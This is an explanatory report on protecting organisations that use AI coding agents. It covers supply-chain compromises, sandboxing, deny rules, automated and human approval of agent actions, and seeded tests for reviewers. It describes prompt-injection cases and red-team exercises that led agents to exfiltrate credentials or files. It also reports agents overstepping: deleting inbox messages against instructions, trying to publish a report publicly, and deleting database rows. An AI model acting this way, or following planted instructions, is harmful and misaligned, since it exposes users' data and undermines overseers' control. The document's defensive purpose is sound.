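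Suppliers can make capture harder by keeping publishing credentials separate from everything else. In March, LiteLLM's scanner only needed to read code, but it ran in the same environment as a token that could publish it. LiteLLM later planned to separate scanning from publishing. PyPI also recommends credentials that expire quickly, because an attacker can use a stolen long-lived token months later. The October key, for example, was exposed in May and still worked in October. The example company can apply the same separation to its own agents by giving the agent that tests code no access to the keys that release it.

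### Trying an update on a few machines first

In a staged rollout, a company installs an update on a few machines, watches them, and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Among these cases, Aqua's experience with its own product comes closest to testing this. Its commercial software contains a copy of Trivy that lags behind the free version, and new code is added only after a security review. The harmful release never reached paying customers, but the lag was not the only reason, because Aqua had also kept the commercial build system separate from the one the attackers entered.

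The first machines to install an update should hold no real credentials. In March, the harmful code in LiteLLM ran during installation, so live keys on a test machine would have been stolen before anyone could check the results. In October, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to Martin.

Testers also have to look for signs of an attack, because checking only that the software still works would have missed all of these attacks except, by luck, the one that crashed McMahon's machine. For postmark-mcp, the example company could have sent ten test emails and compared the recipients in the delivery log with the intended ones, which would have exposed the extra address on the first day. For LiteLLM, it could have listed the outside addresses that the test machine contacted. The March version sent stolen data to an address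 that the attackers had registered only the day before.

A similar test would probably have missed the xz backdoor, which did nothing until the attacker sent it a command. A test machine would therefore have shown no suspicious connections. The errors in testing tools were a clue, but only to someone who did not accept the maintainer's explanation of them.

### Safeguards that nobody checked

Companies ran Trivy to find security problems. It was attractive to attackers because a scanner needs wide access and people don't expect an attack to come from one. Trivy should therefore be subject to the same waiting period, version pinning and narrow permissions as any other package.

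A version label on GitHub, such as "version 0.34", is only a pointer that the owner can move to different code. Many of Trivy's users relied on these labels to keep their version from changing. The attackers moved 76 of the add-on's 77 labels (75 by another count in Aqua's notice), and systems that had used the same label for months ran the new code without any sign of a change. A waiting period might not have helped, because the replacements carried the original dates, some of them several years old. Identifying the code by its fingerprint would have worked, because the attackers couldn't change the code without changing its fingerprint.

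GitHub's website displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua suggests that the attackers may have applied this lock after making their changes, in which case it protected the harmful code. PyPI has closed a related gap. Since July 2026, according to a statement that Willison quotes, it has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. This prevents someone with a stolen publishing token from adding harmful files to a version that people have trusted for years. PyPI knew of no such attack.

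Fingerprints can fail too if nobody compares them. On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, four widely used coding agents. Marketplaces for these agents' add-ons record the fingerprint of the version they reviewed. AIR found that the agents requested that version but never confirmed they had received it. Someone who controlled an add-on's repository could therefore supply different code without the user clicking on anything, and the agent would report that it had installed the reviewed version.

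Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the flaw can be fixed by adding one comparison after the download. By September 21, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed Claude Code and Codex. Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR sells a competing marketplace and says its own customers were unaffected, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. But two of the affected companies changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

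Before Plugin4Shell, a company that reviewed every add-on and recorded every fingerprint would have passed most security audits, but only a test could have shown whether its agent rejected the wrong code. The example company can run seeded tests of this kind with its own harmless packages. It can change a package without changing its label and check whether the installer rejects it, or publish a new version and try to install it before the waiting period ends. It should repeat the tests whenever it updates the installer or the agent, because an update can disable a safeguard.

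## Replacing routine approvals with checks that work

According to the inventory, people at the example company review about 1,160 agent actions a week before they take effect. Of these, 870 are ordinary code edits, and the seeded tests suggest that reviewers would stop about one in seven harmful edits. Asking people to read more carefully is unlikely to help much at that volume. Instead, for each kind of action that now triggers a prompt, the company can forbid it, confine it to a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), let an automated reviewer decide, ask a person about the agent's whole plan, or keep asking about the single action.

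### Forbidding and confining

A ban suits actions that no agent has a good reason to take, such as widening its own access. It takes no reviewer's time, and nobody can get an exception by persuading a reviewer.

But software has to enforce the ban. Many teams write their bans in a file of instructions that the agent reads when it starts, and the agent may not follow them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in such files with the controls built into the agent software. Only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control by its strict standard, and only 16.6% by a looser automated count. The other rules depended on the agent following them.

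According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator's deny rule in Claude Code blocks an action before any automated reviewer evaluates it, and users can't override the rule. But a rule that matches a command's wording can miss the same action worded differently. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness, a filter that checked a command's text instead of its effect, in 52 of their 290 reports. Where possible, the company should also remove the password or access right that the forbidden action needs.

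A sandbox limits many actions at once, and the operating system enforces those limits. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read files and change those in the project folder, but they can't use the network unless somebody allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out whatever it can read if the network were open, and it could change the files that keep it inside the sandbox if its access to files were unrestricted.

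Because the agent can work freely within these limits, it rarely needs to ask for approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A cut of that size would reduce the example company's 870 prompts for ordinary code edits to about 140. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing prevents.

An exercise that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026 provides better evidence for sandboxes. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a seemingly routine task with a hidden step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A model that checks whether actions match the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. A network block would have stopped the transfer regardless of who requested it.

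A sandbox can leak data through the connections it has to allow. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that traffic. An outside report showed that instructions in a planted file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. Before approving an address, companies should therefore check what an agent could do there as well as who owns it.

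Isolation has other drawbacks. Security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's sandbox. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, so isolating file tools and outside connectors requires running the whole program in a container or virtual machine. People are also more likely to turn off a sandbox that blocks too much legitimate work.

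### Asking about the plan or the result

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in ordinary language, and it is easy to change because the agent hasn't started. In plan mode, the agent normally can't edit files until the user approves the plan. The user can then review each edit or leave the reviewing to auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer.

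Plan approval is a good way to check whether the agent has understood the job, but a poor way to catch planted instructions. The agent may not read the hostile text until after the user has approved the plan, and approval alone doesn't prevent the agent from departing from that plan.

A person can also review the finished result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows which files changed instead of which commands ran. In their test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still held back, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

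This only works for actions that software can hold back or undo. Once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone, so YoloFS still requires approval to open sensitive files. Payments and outgoing emails also need a decision beforehand.

### What a useful prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the detailed invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

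Their remedy is a prompt designed around the consequence of the action. It should:

- repeat the user's original restriction word for word;
- show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the software's records and not from the agent's description, with a new check if any of them changes after approval;
- state in one sentence what the action would do in combination with earlier steps;
- link that statement to the evidence for it, and say where evidence is missing.

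In the invoice example, the prompt would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer could compare that with "summary totals only", which appears above it.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
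|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging those facts better reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half the requests were harmful, which would keep reviewers alert, yet they still approved almost a quarter of the harmful ones with the best prompt. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence prompt.

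The software that tracks the consequences was more effective when it blocked actions itself. Across 240 malicious runs with two small language models, blocking cut the number that ended in an unauthorised action from 110 to 13. With blocking, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. But the software needs a complete record of what the tools did. When parts of the record were missing, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 64%. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and sending cases with incomplete evidence to people.

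### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people set rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut their prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for people who ruled on every action and 54% for people helped by an automated reviewer. The difference from the group that ruled on every action is more reliable, because the difference from the group with the reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

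The rules were weak because most of them left the decision to the participants, who usually said yes. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered.

The rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. It isn't clear why, though writing rules may have made them feel already protected. But their rules also determined which prompts they saw, so the two percentages cover different mixes of people and actions, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended.

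In the group with the automated reviewer, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Referring an action to a person adds little protection if the person approves it without checking. The example company should write "never" or "allow" wherever it can, and use "ask" only where somebody has time to answer properly.

### How auto mode reviews an action

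According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. It first applies the user's and the company's allow, ask and deny rules, with some exceptions. Most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder then go ahead without review. A separate model called the classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

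In the design Anthropic first described, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same evidence before making a final decision. The quick judgement alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step cut this to 0.4%. But on a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the second step also raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

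The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. A separate scan checks incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. Because the classifier lacks the agent's explanations and reading material, it sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up or guessed the name of an item it is trying to delete.

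When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user for approval.

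### How often it misses

Besides its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what fraction of manual and auto mode sessions its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode the worse of the two. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode does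 no worse than manual approval, but it isn't enough to show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

Anthropic also had an outside company, Apollo Research, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that drop could have come from fitting the classifier to attacks Anthropic had seen, so a set that Apollo kept to itself is a better test. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

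*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent test of Claude Code, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, across 128 deliberately ambiguous software operations tasks. The goal of each task was clear, but the instructions left open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable.

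Both figures can be right, because a miss rate depends on the cases as well as the reviewer. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" something might or might not cover deleting it permanently. Ji and colleagues filled their test with ambiguous requests like this. If auto mode missed 70% of ambiguous cases and 10% of clear ones, its overall miss rate would be 17% on a workload where 12% of the dangerous actions were ambiguous.

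The two tests also counted different things. In Ji's test, 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Agents often made such edits when the usual command wasn't available. The skipped edits explain only part of the difference, because on the 160 actions the classifier saw, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap with Anthropic's figure to a different workload and don't present it as a contradiction.

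Anthropic has changed auto mode considerably since April. By default, the classifier now runs on a newer model. It checks whether code is going to a public or private place and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It never approves sending secrets outside, even at the user's request. For other dangerous actions, a user's approval must name the specific action and normally covers it only once. These changes address the kind of ambiguity that Ji and colleagues tested, but Anthropic's later results don't show what the 81% would be today. Edits to project files still skip the classifier unless they touch a protected file, such as the agent's own settings. The classifier does check for some dangerous changes when the agent later saves or publishes them to the code's shared history.

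A company that gives vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic reported. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When everyone relies on the same reviewer

An automated reviewer could also go unchecked. Developers who no longer see approval prompts have little reason to wonder what the classifier allows, and its clean record will reassure them just as the agent's did. All customers share the classifier's weaknesses, so an attacker can buy the same product and practise against it in private, which is much harder to do with a particular company's staff. Once an attack works reliably in those trials, the classifier's average miss rate is a poor guide to whether that attack will succeed.

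Wang and colleagues point out that models judging other models' actions also become less accurate on cases unlike those they were trained on. Attacks on auto mode have already worked in small trials. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Rehberger's main attack succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from 23% to 88%. Willison would like to believe Anthropic's results but wants more independent confirmation.

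One reply to this objection is that the people auto mode replaces were also failing in the same way, by approving nearly everything. A supplier can fix a shared flaw for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests, but it can't fix reviewers' fatigue that way. The classifier also performed as well late in a session as early on. These are good reasons to replace unthinking approvals with the classifier, but not to rely on it alone to stop an attacker from causing a loss the company couldn't bear.

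The company needs a second barrier that fails for different reasons than the automated reviewer. Another copy of the same model would probably share the reviewer's mistakes, but a sandbox, a payment limit or a password the agent doesn't have works without relying on a model's judgement. The company should also run seeded tests on the automated reviewer, as it does on human reviewers, and repeat them when the supplier changes the model.

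Auto mode returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks, so the most suspicious actions in the session go to a user who has lost the habit of reading prompts. If the user approves one, auto mode turns back on. The example company could have a security specialist decide these cases instead. Single blocks are too common to investigate every time, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one.

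### Sorting the example company's prompts

The company might divide up its 1,160 weekly reviews like this:

| Kind of action | Reviews now | What replaces them | Reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code edits | 870 | A sandbox, with an automated reviewer for anything that needs to leave it | Almost none |
| Code edits that can touch the customer database | 100 | A person, with a fuller prompt | 100 |
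| Outgoing emails | 90 | Software that allows replies only to the address on record, and a person for other addresses | 50 |
| Payments | 80 | A daily limit for payments under $1,000, and a person for larger ones | 60 |
| Permission changes | 20 | A ban on agents widening their own access, and a person for the rest | 15 |

This leaves about 225 reviews a week. Based on the median times in the inventory, reviewers now spend roughly 3 hours 40 minutes a week on 1,160 actions. If they spent the same time on the remaining reviews, each would get about a minute, which is longer than the typical decision took with the fullest prompts in Hossain's study. Permission changes deserve more than a minute, and they are few enough to get it.

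### Permissions that expire

The sorting won't last if people can gradually undo it by clicking "always allow". Wang and colleagues found that each of these approvals widens what an agent may do, and that the products they surveyed had no systematic way to narrow it again. If eight developers each add one "always allow" rule a month, the company has 96 after a year, many of them for projects that have ended.

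Auto mode suspends permission rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, but restores them when the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive variation of a command run without review. A company can change a setting to send nearly every shell command to the classifier regardless of these rules, which adds some delay.

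For the rest, the example company could set expiry dates, ending a standing permission after 30 days without use and after 90 days in any case. The 30-day limit removes forgotten rules without prompting anyone. Under the 90-day limit, a developer who adds eight rules a month has at most about 24 in force unless they renew some. Much shorter limits would bring back the stream of prompts that led people to click "always allow".

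A standing permission, like a raised limit, should also end early when the thing it covers changes. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after a customer approves it, so the tool may no longer do what the customer approved.

People will click through a renewal request, like any other prompt, unless it includes useful information. It could show that the rule let 400 commands run last month and that three of them contacted an address the company had never used before. If nobody answers, the permission should lapse.

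A prohibition that matters beyond the next few minutes should go in a deny rule, which stays until a person removes it. A user who tells an agent during a session not to publish anything may assume that the instruction will last, but the software can drop it when shortening a long conversation. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of agents losing their instructions this way.

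## Keeping human reviewers able to notice rare attacks

People at the example company now review about 225 agent actions a week, few enough to read properly. But if an attacker gets a harmful request in front of them once in a hundred weeks, it will be one among 22,500. Two effects make them likely to miss it. People who supervise a machine that performs steadily come to watch it less closely, which researchers call automation complacency. People also miss things they seldom see, even when there is no machine to rely on and searching is their only job. Psychologists usually call this the low-prevalence effect.

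### Supervising a machine that performs steadily

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

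After about 20 minutes, the people whose system's performance stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Some of these systems were consistently poor, which suggests that complacency depends on how steady a machine's performance is, as well as how good it is.

Participants whose only task was to watch the system noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was. A developer who approves an agent's database edits in between other work is more like the participants who also had to steer. This is a good reason to set aside time for reviewers to do nothing but review. However, half-hour sessions can't show whether reviewers with no other task would stay attentive through months of harmless requests.

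### Searching for something that is almost never there

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like the X-rays airport screeners examine. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe attributed the increase to people giving up each search sooner after seeing many images without a target.

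Real attacks on a company are much rarer than one in a hundred. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined detection at lower rates, using a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Regularly finding other illegal items didn't keep players alert to the rarest ones. Similarly, a reviewer who often sends back invoices with the wrong total may still overlook a changed bank account.

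The effect also appears in office work. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages (3, 15 or 60 per person). Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters remove more attacks, people get worse at stopping the ones that remain. Filters can still reduce the number of attacks that succeed. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 messages are attacks and that people miss 7% of them, so 35 succeed. A filter that removes 99% of the attacks leaves five among about 500 messages. If people now miss 30%, an average of 1.5 succeed. That is about four times as many as if people still missed 7%, but far fewer than 35. However, a catch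 rate measured before the company installed the filter may not hold afterwards.

Fleck and Mitroff found that many of these misses come from haste. They had 20 people look for a tool among other objects in 1,400 images. Half of the participants could press a key during the next image to reverse their last answer.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with one |
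|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People with the correction key initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, but they corrected well over half of those mistakes. In those cases, they had noticed the tool but had already answered "nothing there" out of habit.

People in this experiment took less than three seconds per image, while a radiologist usually spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a study of radiologists in which rarity made no significant difference. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that trained radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible to the effect. Slower, more expert review may therefore weaken the effect, but a company shouldn't count on it to eliminate it.

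The example company could easily add its own version of the correction key. Its software could hold each approved permission change for ten minutes, during which the reviewer could withdraw the approval. This would help a reviewer who clicked too soon, but not one who read a fraudulent request and believed it.

### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

The experiments on rare targets used images and emails, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an AI coding agent in a laboratory. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and one with a defect that made the checks fail and produced a comment exposing the problem. Participants were told that passing the checks did not guarantee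 a correct program.

Of the 72 tasks with hidden defects, 71 had usable results, and participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of those (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking reviewers how sure they are won't reveal which reviews were weak. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

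In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. But in 23 tasks they checked the agent's work only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those they didn't realise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

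Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer would have led to more catches. Keyboard activity was not a good guide to careful review, because participants spent a smaller share of their time typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but could not reliably tell from either who was reviewing well.

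After the first round, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%). They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Every participant received the feedback, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice.

*Looks Fine to Me* also suggests that alertness can fade quickly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). If alertness disappears after a single good result, occasional reminders that agents can fail would be almost useless.

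But that 9% comes from only six people, who did two such tasks each, with one result missing. Two more fixed defects would have raised it to 27%. The 95% Wilson intervals are 31% to 69% for the first group and 2% to 38% for the second. These intervals overlap, and they are too narrow because they treat two results from the same person as independent. The researchers' test, which allowed for this, gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Some tasks were also much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they still call it suggestive. Over the whole study, participants did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

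The defects were ordinary programming errors, not attacks, and at least one participant said the low stakes gave little reason to check harder. A professional reviewing real payments might take more care. But hidden defects appeared in a third of the tasks, far more often than a reviewer at work would encounter an attack.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that people's attention lapses. To judge an agent's work, a person has to know the job, look for evidence and doubt plausible explanations. Someone who mostly approves finished work gets little practice at this, so their skills fade while the agent takes on harder tasks. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar pattern in industrial control the "irony of automation", because it leaves operators least prepared when the automation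 fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers then treat those approvals as evidence that an agent did well, training could reward agents for producing requests that discourage scrutiny, even if no developer intends it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely, that explanations can increase misplaced trust,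 and that no interface can relieve an employee's fatigue.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. The reply is that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on people's preferences relies on the same fallible human judgement. A simpler answer for a company worried about attackers is that an agent with excellent values can still receive a poisoned update or a convincing false invoice.

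The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for lapses in attention. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often gave agents long tasks were no worse at fixing hidden defects than those who seldom did, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers happened within single sessions, which suggests tiredness or habit more than lost skill. The example company can check for lasting decline by comparing each reviewer's catch rate on seeded tests from quarter to quarter.

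### Tests modelled on airport screening

Airports have long used seeded tests to deal with the rare-target effect. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a false image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. According to Becker and colleagues, a screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take more training.

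These tests are mainly used to train and measure screeners, but they may also improve detection directly. In Becker's first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the images contained one. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed 50 test images, each containing a T, into one block of 250 ordinary images, which raised the share of images with a T to a quarter. After each test image, the student saw where the T was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The other students received their extra images in a single batch halfway through, which worked about equally well.

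The benefit was mostly limited to targets like those in the tests. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew students' eyes towards shapes like the tested letter but didn't make them inspect more of the image. The example company's tests should therefore cover all the kinds of harm it fears most, including changed bank details, unexpected recipients and requests for wider access. Even then, the tests may do little against a method that nobody at the company has thought of.

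It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In a study described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners examined five sets of bags. They did better on the fourth set, which contained many more weapons, and stayed better on the fifth, when weapons were rare again. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, the improvement seemed to disappear after one correct task. A batch of threats may have a longer effect than a single failure, but the two studies differ too much to be sure. The company can record how long it has been since each reviewer's last test, and test more often if reviewers miss more as that time increases.

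### Prompt feedback

A reviewer who approves a seeded test won't know it was a mistake unless someone tells them. Prompt feedback also keeps a reviewer who refuses a test from investigating a fictional attack. But Becker's last experiment suggests that feedback is not why people find more rare targets. The tests seem to work by making targets feel more common. A monthly report on how many tests the team failed would therefore be a poor substitute for placing tests among the real requests.

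Feedback may help reviewers more if it shows what evidence would have revealed the problem. In the billing task, for example, a participant who learned only that the program was wrong might have rerun the same example more carefully next time.

### What seeded tests cost

People who expect more threats also raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a later study in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target. Becker found no such increase, possibly because a T is easier to tell from an L than a weapon is from other items in a suitcase. Agent requests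 are often ambiguous, so the company should expect some extra false alarms.

Making one request in ten a test would mean adding 25 tests a week to the 225 real requests. At $5 each, that costs $125 in reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers also wrongly refuse another 2% of real requests, or 4.5 a week, and sorting out each one costs $50. The total is $350 a week, plus the work of writing the tests. If attacks that have to pass a reviewer would otherwise cost an average of $10,000 a week, raising the catch rate by 3.5 percentage points would cover the $350.

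A test rate of one in ten is a compromise between reducing missed attacks and saving reviewers' time. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, participants without the correction key missed 31% of tools when tools appeared in 2% of searches, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 10% when they appeared in 50%. Raising the test rate from one in ten to one in two would add 200 tests a week, and reviewers would spend almost half their time on fictional requests.

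Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If every false invoice comes from an unfamiliar supplier on a Monday morning, reviewers will soon learn to look for those signs. Their scores will rise, but they will be no better at stopping a real attack. To check for this, the company can keep some tests of a kind that its reviewers have never seen. If they catch 90% of the familiar tests and 40% of the new ones, 40% is the better estimate of how often they would catch a real attack. The people who write the tests should not review requests, and they should retire each test after a few uses.

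Reviewers should know that tests exist, but they need to treat every suspicious request as real. A reviewer who assumes a request is a test may refuse a genuine attack without telling anyone, leaving the attacker free to try again with another reviewer. The company should therefore require reviewers to report every request they refuse as suspicious, and tell them whether it was a test only after they report it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun ran a similar arrangement at a large company for 15 months, sending simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees during their normal work and giving them a button to report suspicious messages.

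Testing employees is also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, but warn that a company could reuse the results in performance reviews, and that people start to work towards any measure used to judge them. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the company must also count wrongful refusals. When a reviewer misses a test, a break, a change of task or some training is better than a penalty.

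### Fewer and longer reviews

The remaining remedies change how the company organises the work. The company could divide its reviewers' 3 hours 40 minutes a week into nine sessions of roughly 25 minutes in which reviewing is the only task. This would resemble the condition in which Parasuraman's participants noticed failures efficiently. Agents would sometimes have to wait for the next session, so urgent requests would need a reviewer on call.

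Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews all of it at once. A reviewer can then see how related actions fit together, such as a new supplier, a changed approval limit and a large payment. The software would have to hold the agent's changes until the review, as YoloFS does.

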